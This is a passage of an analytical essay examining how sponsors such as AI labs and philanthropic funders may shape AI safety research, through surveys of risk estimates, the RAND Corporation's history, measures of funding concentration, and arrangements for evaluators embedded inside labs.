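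| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did and about misinformation a third as often. A chatbot that invents facts annoys the customers who pay for it, while misinformation mostly hurts other people. One would expect this pattern if commercial interest influenced which questions companies study. The counts are small, though, and a keyword search can miss papers that use different words.

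The study sorts papers by the author's employer, not by who funded the work, so a professor with a grant from Google counts as a university author. It also leaves out independent non-profits such as METR and Redwood, so it can't show how philanthropic funding affects research. The researchers blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk for the companies' priorities, but a count of topics can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers also have an interest of their own. They work at the AI Disclosures Project, which has funding from the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation, and they recommend that companies give outside researchers more data.

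### Interviews with people in the field

People who work in AI policy can describe influence that never appears in a publication. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February of that year with experts in government, universities and civil society. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. In ten interviews, experts named the capture of academic research as an important way for companies to influence policy.

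A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies needn't pay anyone to think differently, because they can back people whose sincere beliefs already suit them. An ethics researcher recalled asking a group of sharp critics of corporate influence at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59 percent of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had an author with financial ties to large technology companies.

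Most of the experts did not believe American AI policy was captured. They worried mainly about companies getting weak rules or none, and only three interviews dealt with companies using rules to limit competition. The interviewer showed them a list of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, and the list probably brought some answers to mind. The study measures experts' impressions of influence, not researchers' conclusions.

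Wei was a fellow at RAND, and gifts to RAND paid for the study. RAND had received money for AI research from Open Philanthropy the year before. The study covers influence by companies and leaves influence by philanthropists to other researchers. Nothing suggests that a donor asked for this, but the researchers would probably have noticed a similar choice of question in a university department funded by Google.

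Ahmed and colleagues (2024) did study the philanthropists' side, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They examined four parts of the AI safety community: its web forums and career advice, its forecasting, its research papers and its prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Their opening example is an invented student who joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and reads the forums' safety papers in the evenings. This student already holds the community's beliefs before anyone pays them.

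Ahmed and colleagues' research is qualitative and doesn't follow a comparable community with different funders. But they mention an event that works as a rough test. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, began giving large sums to the AI safety community, then closed the same year when his exchange went bankrupt. The community kept the same ideas. If its beliefs had depended on the money, some of them should have weakened, although other donors remained and may have replaced the lost funding.

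Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* also describes researchers who formed their own intellectual community outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main donor, so the publication had no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness. People who learn from the same forums can share an error that did not come from a funder.

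The newest study of this kind, *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. It recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. About 71 percent worked in universities. The survey asked how useful they found research with human participants, compared with methods such as automated benchmarks, for studying four dangers, including human extinction.

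Bo and colleagues measured some of the researchers' conclusions, but compared them by discipline, not by sponsor. Researchers from technical, social and policy backgrounds largely agreed about how serious the dangers were. Almost everyone in the sample cared enough about AI's dangers to work on them, which makes this agreement less surprising. Governance researchers thought the dangers were closer than the others did, and technical researchers saw less advantage in studying people than social researchers did.

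Their interviews show how money can affect evidence even when nobody prefers a particular result. One researcher lost a grant and had to drop a $300,000 study of how people work with AI. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. A field that is short of money will produce many benchmarks and few experiments on people, whatever its funders believe. Respondents rated lack of time as an even greater obstacle than lack of funding.

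A policy manager at a non-profit told the researchers that labs have business reasons to make their models look "extremely robust". A governance researcher at a university said of the conference that "the safety groups have money and presence". These two people, who work in the same discipline, raised the two complaints in the capture debate, one about the companies and one about the philanthropists.

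There is more evidence about AI companies' influence on governments than about their influence on researchers. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied news coverage of large international AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and compared AI companies' techniques with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage can document these techniques but can't show how common they are, because reporters write about conflict more readily than about meetings where nothing improper happened. The study also doesn't test whether safety researchers changed their conclusions.

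### Estimates of the danger from different positions

AI Impacts, a research group, has measured one conclusion by repeatedly asking people who publish at leading AI conferences how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the fourth survey, which ran in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent, up from 16.2 percent. The median probably rose more than the mean because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one round number to the next.

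AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (about 10 percent) and analysed 1,580 of them. Most of the respondents don't work in AI safety, so neither Coefficient Giving nor a lab's safety team is likely to have paid for their opinions. The survey's organisers think researchers at frontier labs are under-represented, because the labs now publish less at these conferences.

A low response rate matters if worried people answer more often. In the survey, 51 percent of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. If 14 percent of researchers who hold that view replied and only 8 percent of the others did, the true share of worried researchers would be about 37 percent, and the overall response rate would still be about 10 percent. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such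 surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

An audience at Harvard gives some idea of how large self-selection can be. Before a public event on the subject, the median answer to nearly the same question was about 50 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). No sponsor had paid these people to be afraid. They came because the topic interested them. (The organisers had also changed the wording slightly and asked more than two years after the 2023 survey, so not all of the difference is self-selection.)

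The few risk estimates available from people inside the labs come from those who chose to share them. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 percent, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes him calling that "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about half.

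Nanda and Irving spoke in filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. According to a Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews with current and former lab staff. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety team members are over-represented. The interviews can show that lab employees are able to say such things in public, but not what a typical employee thinks.

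Surveys that recorded respondents' employers have been small. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at labs, universities and non-profits, and 44 replied. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that the future would lose much of its value because AI systems did not do what their operators intended. With 44 answers from about half a dozen organisations, one or two people could change any organisation's average.

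Professional forecasters have been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on earlier questions) gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 percent. Both groups answered the same questions for the same organiser, so the gap can't be due to who ran the study. The experts may have given a higher figure because they know more about AI, or because people who already thought the danger was large were more likely to enter the field.

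| Group | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 10% |
| Audience of a Harvard event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median about 50% |
| People working on AI risk, 2021 | Great loss of value because AI doesn't do as intended | Median 30% |
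| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Hubinger, at Anthropic | Extinction within a decade | Above 10% |
| Nanda, at Google DeepMind | Extinction | At least 10% |
| Irving, formerly at two labs | Extinction | About 50% |

The estimates are higher among people closer to the subject, but those people also differ from others in their funding, training, friends and prior beliefs. People seldom apply to work on a risk they think is negligible, or join a lab if they think building AI is unforgivable. A table like this would therefore look much the same even if sponsors had never changed anyone's mind.

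Differences within each group are also larger than most differences between groups. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that AI researchers' answers in 2023 ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel of experts disagrees about much narrower questions. A quarter of its members gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 percent or less.

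The wording of a question can change researchers' forecasts more than a sponsor's money plausibly could. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098, so the change in wording alone moved the date by 56 years. A study comparing sponsors would therefore have to keep the wording identical.

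Two studies could support better comparisons. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society rated the same list of risks. All needed experience or publications in the field, which excludes people who dismissed the subject early and moved to other work. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Testing for influence with either study would require the answers broken down by sponsor and some measure of what respondents had thought earlier.

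### Arguments that are older than the money

Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Anthropic can't have paid for the early arguments that AI could be catastrophic, because those arguments were published before any of the three was funding AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that the catastrophe of "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines grew more capable. Bo and colleagues trace the modern field's concern with existential risk to a 2008 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, the year OpenAI started, and Anthropic started in 2021.

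Early writers on AI safety had sponsors too. Yudkowsky's institute depended on donations, and some of the donors presumably liked what he wrote. But the sums were tiny by later standards, and a young researcher who wanted money or status in 2008 had little reason to choose the subject.

The dates are strong evidence that the later funders did not create the main arguments by pressure, but they are no evidence against selection. A funder that found Bostrom convincing in 2015 could hire people who agreed with him. Ten years later, his argument would have hundreds of paid defenders, while an equally old objection might have a handful of unpaid ones.

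The field also reached some of its conclusions long after it began receiving money. Anthropic argued in 2023 that researchers need very capable models to study the worst dangers, when it was already building such models for sale. The people who proposed that labs should admit outside evaluators hoped to do the evaluating themselves. Wiener's and Bostrom's earlier work is not evidence that either conclusion is independent.

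Changes in opinion across the wider field don't closely follow the philanthropists' budgets. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022. It moved up to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The larger of these last two shifts followed the release of ChatGPT, and both came before Coefficient more than tripled its technical safety grants in 2025. The researchers surveyed were probably reacting to the technology. Philanthropists may still have had an indirect effect, since they were already paying for some of the arguments and articles these researchers read.

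### People who changed employers

What people say after leaving a lab can be compared with what they said while it employed them. Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026. He wrote that fear of AI among the people who build it was not a marketing stunt. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express more fear in private.

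If Coxon is right, lab staff censor their more alarming views, and their public warnings deserve more weight than they usually get. That would contradict the theory that labs exaggerate the danger to promote their products. But he is one witness, he named none of the people he described, and what counts as softened phrasing is partly a matter of taste. Good Ventures also gave him a scholarship before he worked at the labs, so his fears may partly reflect its choice of whom to fund.

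Other former lab employees have voiced similar concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, told Palisade that probably nobody would control a superintelligent AI. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Former OpenAI employees might once have kept quiet because of the company's old exit agreements. But the interviews were recorded after these people had left, so they don't show what they would have said on camera while a lab employed them.

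Hubinger's case counts against the claim that labs silence their staff. He repeated Coxon's warning while he still worked at Anthropic, writing "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He had previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so joining a lab evidently did not turn him into a sceptic. Joining may have changed his views on subjects where Anthropic has more at stake, such as whether the company should stop.

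Nanda told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. His reason for staying sounds sincere, but it rests on the belief that a well-paid employee would find most comfortable. Mary Phuong, another researcher there, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Her candour is welcome, but viewers can't tell from it in which direction to correct for any bias.

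Paul Christiano has worked for a lab, a non-profit and a government institute. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). None of these employers seems to have argued him out of his concern, though a sceptic can reply that all of them hired him because of it.

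People with lab ties can also reject the warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade works for the security company SentinelOne and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he called the extinction arguments science fiction that helps the labs recruit a certain kind of person. He was criticising a company he advises, which makes his independence more credible, but he could still be wrong about the arguments. As a security specialist, he may take familiar attacks more seriously than unfamiliar ones.

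### The letter from lab employees

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI labs signed a public letter about slowing the development of AI. Many lab employees hold shares in their companies, and a slowdown could lower the value of those shares. If the signers expected to lose money, they signed against their own financial interest, and their letter deserves more weight than the same letter from university professors.

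But a slowdown that applies to every lab could protect the companies that are already ahead. Suppose an employee thinks it would raise the value of her shares by 10 percent if it held back new rivals, and lower it by 20 percent if it mostly delayed sales. She breaks even when the chance p of the first result satisfies

0.10p = 0.20(1 − p), or p = 2/3.

She expects to lose money if she thinks protection from rivals is less likely than that, and to gain if she thinks it is more likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody has asked the signers for their own estimates.

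A call for one's own employer to stop alone would be much harder to explain by self-interest, since the lab would lose ground to its rivals. Irving came close to this argument when he told Reuters that the companies overstate how far the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. But he no longer worked for a lab when he said it. Asking the signers whether they would support a unilateral pause by their own company would help distinguish the two explanations better than the letter does.

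The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. If the labs together had 20,000 employees (another invented figure), 1,100 would be 5.5 percent. Safety researchers were probably more likely to sign than salespeople. Encode AI, a grantee of Tallinn's fund, helped to organise the letter. That could explain how it reached so many people, but a small advocacy group had nothing to offer that would make 1,100 well-paid engineers sign something they didn't believe.

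The letter weakens one version of the pressure argument, because employees who feared dismissal for any public doubt about their company's pace would not have signed in such numbers. But signing a letter alongside many others is safer than publishing a paper that shows a fault in the employer's best-selling model. Google DeepMind reportedly blocked a paper of roughly that kind.

### Which routes of influence the evidence fits

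| Evidence | Routes it supports | Routes it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Companies study accuracy more than universities do, and misinformation less | Choice of questions | None |
| Company-funded papers receive more citations | Selection of prominent people, weakly | None |
| A former congressional staffer says companies back people who already agree with them | Selection | Pressure as the main route |
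| Studies with human participants cost far more than computational papers | Choice of questions, through cost | None |
| The community kept its ideas after the FTX Future Fund closed | Shared background | Pressure from that fund |
| Estimates are higher among people who work on AI risk | Selection, pressure and shared background equally | None |
| AI experts and superforecasters disagreed in the same tournament | Selection and shared background | Pressure as a full explanation |
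| The main arguments came before the large funders and most frontier labs | Selection and shared background | Pressure as the origin of the arguments |
| Lab employees warn of extinction under their own names | Selection into safety teams | Pressure to reassure the public |
| Coxon says that colleagues sound more worried in private | Self-censorship | Pressure to exaggerate the danger |
| Google DeepMind reportedly blocked papers | Control of publication | None |
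| More than 1,100 lab employees signed a letter about a slowdown | Shared background, and possibly self-interest | Pressure to stay silent |

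## Remedies for dependence on a sponsor

A remedy has to match the way a sponsor influences research. If AI safety funders mostly hire people who already agree with them, a contract that bars the funders from editing reports will change little. The table lists the main proposals and the kinds of influence each could weaken.

| Remedy | What it can weaken | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More large funders | Pressure and self-censorship | Selection, if the new funders choose the same kinds of people |
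| Public grants | Selection by private donors | Political pressure and the choice of questions |
| Endowments and long unrestricted grants | Pressure after the gift | Selection of who receives it |
| Refusing lab money | Pressure through payment | Control over access, and hopes of a job at a lab |
| Disclosure | Readers' misplaced trust | Every route, though readers can allow for it |
| Recusal | Self-censorship by people with ties | Shared background |
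| A right to publish | Suppression of findings | The lab's choice of what evaluators see |

### RAND after 1966

RAND tried to diversify its clients, taking work from several sponsors so that none could dictate terms. In the early 1960s its main alternative to the Air Force was the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where Robert McNamara was trying to control the Air Force's spending. Each contract from McNamara's office made RAND less dependent on the Air Force but gave the Air Force another reason to distrust it.

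Franklin Collbohm may have lost his job as RAND's president over the dispute between the Air Force and McNamara. Johnson writes in *A Litany of Horrors* that the dispute forced Collbohm out in 1966. Time's *Top Hand at Rand* reported that year only that he would retire in December. Both could be true, since organisations often describe a forced departure as a retirement.

According to a grant summary in the Grantome database, RAND's trustees decided on 14 July 1966 to end its exclusive focus on the military and enter social welfare research. Time put the military share of RAND's research under Collbohm at 95 percent. Frank Stanton, who chaired the trustees, recalled in the Columbia University Libraries oral history that he had wanted at least half of RAND's income to come from non-military projects. Collbohm's successor, Henry Rowen, told Time that there was a great need for better analysis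 of public policy and that RAND could supply it.

Politics also affected who got work in RAND's new market. Hounshell reports that Rowen thought he had won RAND the job of running the Urban Institute, a new centre for social policy research, but President Lyndon Johnson's chief of domestic policy, Joseph Califano, kept RAND out. In 1968 RAND founded an institute in New York with the support of the mayor, John Lindsay. The institute was meant to bring the kind of management thinking that McNamara had used at the Pentagon into city agencies. So New York hired RAND largely for the way it already thought, and RAND's methods stayed much the same as it moved from bombers to city services.

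Even after RAND found other clients, the military's share of its work rose and fell with the defence budget. Domestic research caught up with national security research in the late 1970s. During the military build-up under President Reagan, national security research rose again to about 80 percent of RAND's budget, and it fell back after the Cold War.

By 2022 RAND no longer needed the Air Force to survive. Its income that financial year was $356.2 million, according to RAND's own figures, reported in InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation*.

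| Source | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense and other national security agencies | 62.1 | 17% |
| Department of Health and Human Services and related agencies | 55.7 | 16% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 54.3 | 15% |
| Air Force | 47.4 | 13% |
| Army | 41.8 | 12% |
| Other federal agencies | 11.6 | 3% |
| Everyone else | 83.3 | 23% |

The Air Force could not have closed RAND by withdrawing its funding, but the federal government as a whole supplied 77 percent of RAND's money. The concentration index is about 0.12 if each source in the full list counts as one funder, which is the better figure for judging whether a single agency can threaten RAND. It is about 0.60 if all the federal agencies count as one, which is better for judging whether Congress or a president can.

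RAND also seems to have built the reserve that Stanton wanted. In the 2023 financial year its assets exceeded its liabilities by about $466 million, and it spent $413 million. Some of those assets must be buildings and donations restricted to particular purposes, so RAND could not necessarily have used them to cover a year's spending.

It is harder to show that RAND's conclusions became freer. RAND says requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics. It uses gifts and a modest endowment for projects that are too new or too urgent to attract a client. A small fund of this kind existed before Stanton became chairman. He recalled in Columbia University Libraries' *Frank Stanton* (2006) that it paid for work the Air Force hadn't thought of, and that the Air Force was frequently "delighted" with the results. He was sure some projects had upset the Air Force, but he couldn't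 name one. Independent money therefore let RAND choose more of its questions, but Stanton's recollection doesn't show that it led to many conclusions the Air Force disliked.

James Quinlivan, who had worked at RAND since the 1970s, was less reassuring about having several sponsors. When Samaan (2012), in *The Work of Legitimizing Political Agendas*, asked him how RAND could satisfy both the Air Force and the Army, which were rivals, he answered with a hint of a smile, "Simply by not achieving it." He added that RAND's work sometimes "resembles advocacy more than research".

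RAND's structure helps explain his answer. In 1982 it founded the Arroyo Center, which RAND describes as the Army's only federally funded centre for studies and analysis. An analyst there works for the Army, whatever share of RAND's total income the Army provides. If RAND's Army analysts favour the Army and its Air Force analysts favour the Air Force, RAND as a whole will look balanced even though neither group is independent. Quinlivan was one researcher making a wry remark, and he said only that this happened sometimes. But it was an admission against his employer's interest, so it is more credible than RAND's statement that evidence alone guides its research.

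There is clear evidence that diversification made RAND more secure and widened the range of subjects it studied, but too little to establish that it made RAND more candid. RAND had already contradicted the Air Force over bombers and bases when it had few other clients. A historian would have to find that it did so more often, or on more important matters, after 1966.

### Two large funders instead of one

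One adviser to wealthy donors has recalled grantees asking what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He has argued for more large funders in AI safety and other causes, and would rather have two organisations of Coefficient's present size than one twice as big. He compares the current situation to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, because one programme officer's decision can determine whether a grantee survives.

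He also worries about honest mistakes. If one funder wrongly rejects 40 percent of good projects, and a second funder makes mistakes at the same rate but independently, only 16 percent of good projects will fail to find a backer. If the second funder relies on the same advisers and copies their errors, the figure will stay at 40 percent.

A single funder can also collapse suddenly. The adviser points to FTX, whose collapse did great damage although its foundation had supplied only a small part of the money. He doubts that one organisation can be good at making grants of every size, because a $100,000 grant to a new group needs a quick decision and a tolerance for risk that would be reckless with $100 million.

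One objection is that senior grantmakers are scarce, so new foundations might hire Coefficient's staff and reproduce its opinions. The adviser replies that there are plenty of able people outside effective altruism, including many of the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. That is a good answer for global health, but a former aid worker might need years to learn to judge research on AI models.

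The objection matters most for selection, because a second funder corrects the field's lean only if it chooses a different mix of people. In the earlier invented example, a sponsor funded thirty researchers who thought a technology was dangerous and ten who didn't. If a second sponsor with the same tastes funds fifteen more who are worried and five more who aren't, three quarters of the published researchers will still be worried. If it instead funds five who are worried and fifteen who aren't, the proportion falls to 58 percent.

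Having more funders would also duplicate effort. Two foundations might unknowingly pay for the same project, and would have to spend time comparing notes to prevent this. The adviser accepts that inexperienced foundations would probably make worse grants at first, but he thinks the long-term benefits are worth it.

The most serious objection is that a harmful project needs only one enthusiastic backer. If each funder has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly supporting a particular harmful project, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of n funders will do so is

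1 − 0.95ⁿ.

That gives 5 percent for one funder, about 10 percent for two and 54 percent for fifteen. The adviser expects fewer than fifteen new foundations of comparable size, and he says funders who share information can talk each other out of mistakes. If the fifteen agreed to support a risky project only when at least two of them favoured it, the chance would fall from 54 to 17 percent. But the rule would also make it harder to fund a good project that most of them disliked, and funding such projects is one of the main reasons for wanting more funders.

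The adviser supports his case with the example of Warren Buffett, who in 2006 committed most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of creating a second foundation of similar size. Buffett later left the foundation out of his planned bequests and then out of his mid-year gifts. The adviser admits that Buffett may not have acted out of concern about concentrated power, so the example shows only that such arrangements can end.

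His argument that more funders would reduce the pressure on grantees is persuasive, because a grantee with a realistic second source of money can publish something its main funder dislikes and expect to survive. Whether more funders would also bring more diverse opinions, as he claims, depends on whom they hire and where their money comes from. He says that the only donors who could match Good Ventures are the AI companies' co-founders, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

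### When the new donors own shares in the lab

In an invented example, an evaluator has an income of $10 million, 70 percent of it from one funder and the rest from three small donors. None of the four owns shares in the lab that the evaluator assesses. Two new donors, whose entire wealth is in that lab's shares, then offer $3 million a year each.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Main funder | $7 million (70%) | $7 million (43.75%) |
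| Three small donors | $3 million (30%) | $3 million (18.75%) |
| Two donors with shares in the lab | None | $6 million (37.5%) |
| Total income | $10 million | $16 million |
| Concentration index | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Income from wealth held in the lab's shares | None | 37.5% |

The evaluator is now better protected against its main funder. If that funder had left before, the evaluator would have kept $3 million. Now it would keep $9 million, nearly its whole original budget. By the usual measure, its funding is about half as concentrated as before.

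More than a third of the evaluator's income now depends on the company it is supposed to judge. If the company's shares lose half their value and the two donors halve their gifts, the evaluator loses $3 million, or about 19 percent of its budget. Before the two donors began giving, the same fall in the share price would not have reduced its income.

The index misses this because it treats the two donors as separate, although one event would hurt both of them. Counting them as a single funder raises it to 0.34, but that is still well below the original 0.52. A better check is to measure exposure directly. Multiply each donor's share of the evaluator's income, s, by the fraction of that donor's wealth held in the lab, x, and add the results:

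E = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ + …

In the example, E rises from 0 to 0.375. If the new donors sold enough shares to keep only a fifth of their wealth in the lab, E would fall to 0.075 while the evaluator's income stayed the same. Evaluators who expect large gifts from AI fortunes could therefore publish both figures. Asking donors with shares in one lab to support only evaluators of its rivals would be a poor solution, because those donors might gain from a harsh report on a rival.

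### Public money, endowments and refusals

Governments can pay for research that neither a philanthropist nor a lab wants to support. In July 2025 the British AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with grants of up to £1 million. Public grants can weaken private donors' influence over which research gets funded if the reviewers come from outside the donors' circle and applicants don't need to know anyone at Coefficient Giving.

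The British fund also shows the limits of this remedy. It was worth about $20 million, a twentieth of the value of the AI safety grants Coefficient published that year. It also had private backers, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, whose parent company is a large investor in Anthropic. A researcher who took a grant to escape lab money might therefore have received some anyway.

Governments have interests as sponsors too, as the British institute's narrower mission and the US Senate's 1958 vote against studies of surrender show. Researchers who depend on public money may avoid subjects that anger politicians. Public grants add most to researchers' independence when they also have private grants, because governments and private funders are unlikely to object to the same findings.

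Endowments remove the need to raise money again, but they are expensive. An organisation that spends 4 percent of its endowment a year needs $250 million to fund a $10 million budget. If METR turned the roughly $71 million in commitments it announced in August 2026 into an endowment, it would have only about $2.8 million a year at that rate. Donors who expect dangerous AI within a few years also have little reason to put money into an endowment when it could pay for work now.

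Long unrestricted grants cost less than endowments and bring some of the same benefit. Over twelve years, an organisation with annual grants has to ask its funder for money twelve times, while one with three-year grants asks four times. Between requests, the funder can complain but can't easily punish the organisation. Neither endowments nor long grants change whom funders choose to support. An endowed organisation can also go on doing poor work for decades because nobody has the power to stop it.

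An evaluator that takes no money from a lab can't be pressured by the threat of losing it. METR already refuses payment from the labs and donations from their employees. But labs such as Anthropic can still refuse METR access, and turning down lab money makes an evaluator more dependent on philanthropists. It also leaves donors paying for checks on companies that could easily afford to fund them.

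### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosing a sponsor affects how far readers should believe a researcher's work, even though it doesn't change what the researcher writes. But readers can correct for the sponsor's influence only if they know which conclusion the sponsor wants, and in AI safety they often don't.

Disclosure rules also have to cover more than direct clients. A client list, such as Epoch AI now publishes, wouldn't reveal that a donor owns shares in a lab, or that an evaluator is waiting for a job offer from one. The AI Evaluator Forum could close both gaps in its own standard by adding a question about each.

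Recusal goes further by removing people with ties from the decision, but in a small field many people have them. If half of a team of twelve had worked at the lab, lived with its staff or applied for jobs there, a strict rule would leave six people to do the work. Narrower rules would exclude fewer people. An evaluator could bar people from reviewing a lab if they had worked there in the past two years, had a partner there or had applied for a job there, while letting them review other labs. No rule about personal ties would exclude people who merely share the lab's general view of AI.

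### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Amodei cited the precedent of bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority.

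Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees get access similar to what Anthropic's own risk team has. They can't see users' data, legal material or information about the models' design. Anthropic can't forbid METR to publish, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow, predefined categories. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, adds that Anthropic has given the six employees company hardware and a place to work.

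These terms are clearly better on publication than the ones METR accepted from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry. But they don't address METR's worry about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders again, and working every day in Anthropic's offices may add to METR's social ties with lab staff.

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, while non-profits in Anthropic's pilots would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. A group of evaluators has said in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the lab they assess. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't be financially dependent on it. Accenture may meet Anthropic's standard because it is large enough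 to survive without Anthropic, but the managers of the joint business would still have reason to fear a harsh report.

| Check | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who may publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR, with limited redactions | Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Depends on the terms of access | Anthropic |
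| White House accord | Each company | Not settled | Not settled | Each company |
| Audit of a listed American company | Outside directors | The audited company | The auditor's opinion appears with the accounts | Outside directors, and the company must tell investors |

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI said it was keeping its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to fuller access. The episode shows how easily a company can replace a demanding voluntary promise with a weaker one.

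Embedded evaluators also rely on employees to tell them where to look. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. An evaluator with a guaranteed right to publish could still miss a problem if the people who knew about it kept quiet, so access agreements should also protect staff who talk to evaluators.

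The White House accord of 29 September adds little protection. Its signatories agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC reports that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access to give them or who they should report to. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its evaluator can look for another or stop using one.

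An audit law such as Illinois's prevents a lab from responding to a harsh evaluator by having no evaluator at all. But the lab can still replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one unless the law lets someone else choose. California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. Developers could have chosen whichever approved body seemed easiest to satisfy, although the Attorney General could have withdrawn that body's approval. AB 1405, another California bill, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register makes it easier to expose a bad auditor, but the labs would still have chosen and paid their auditors.

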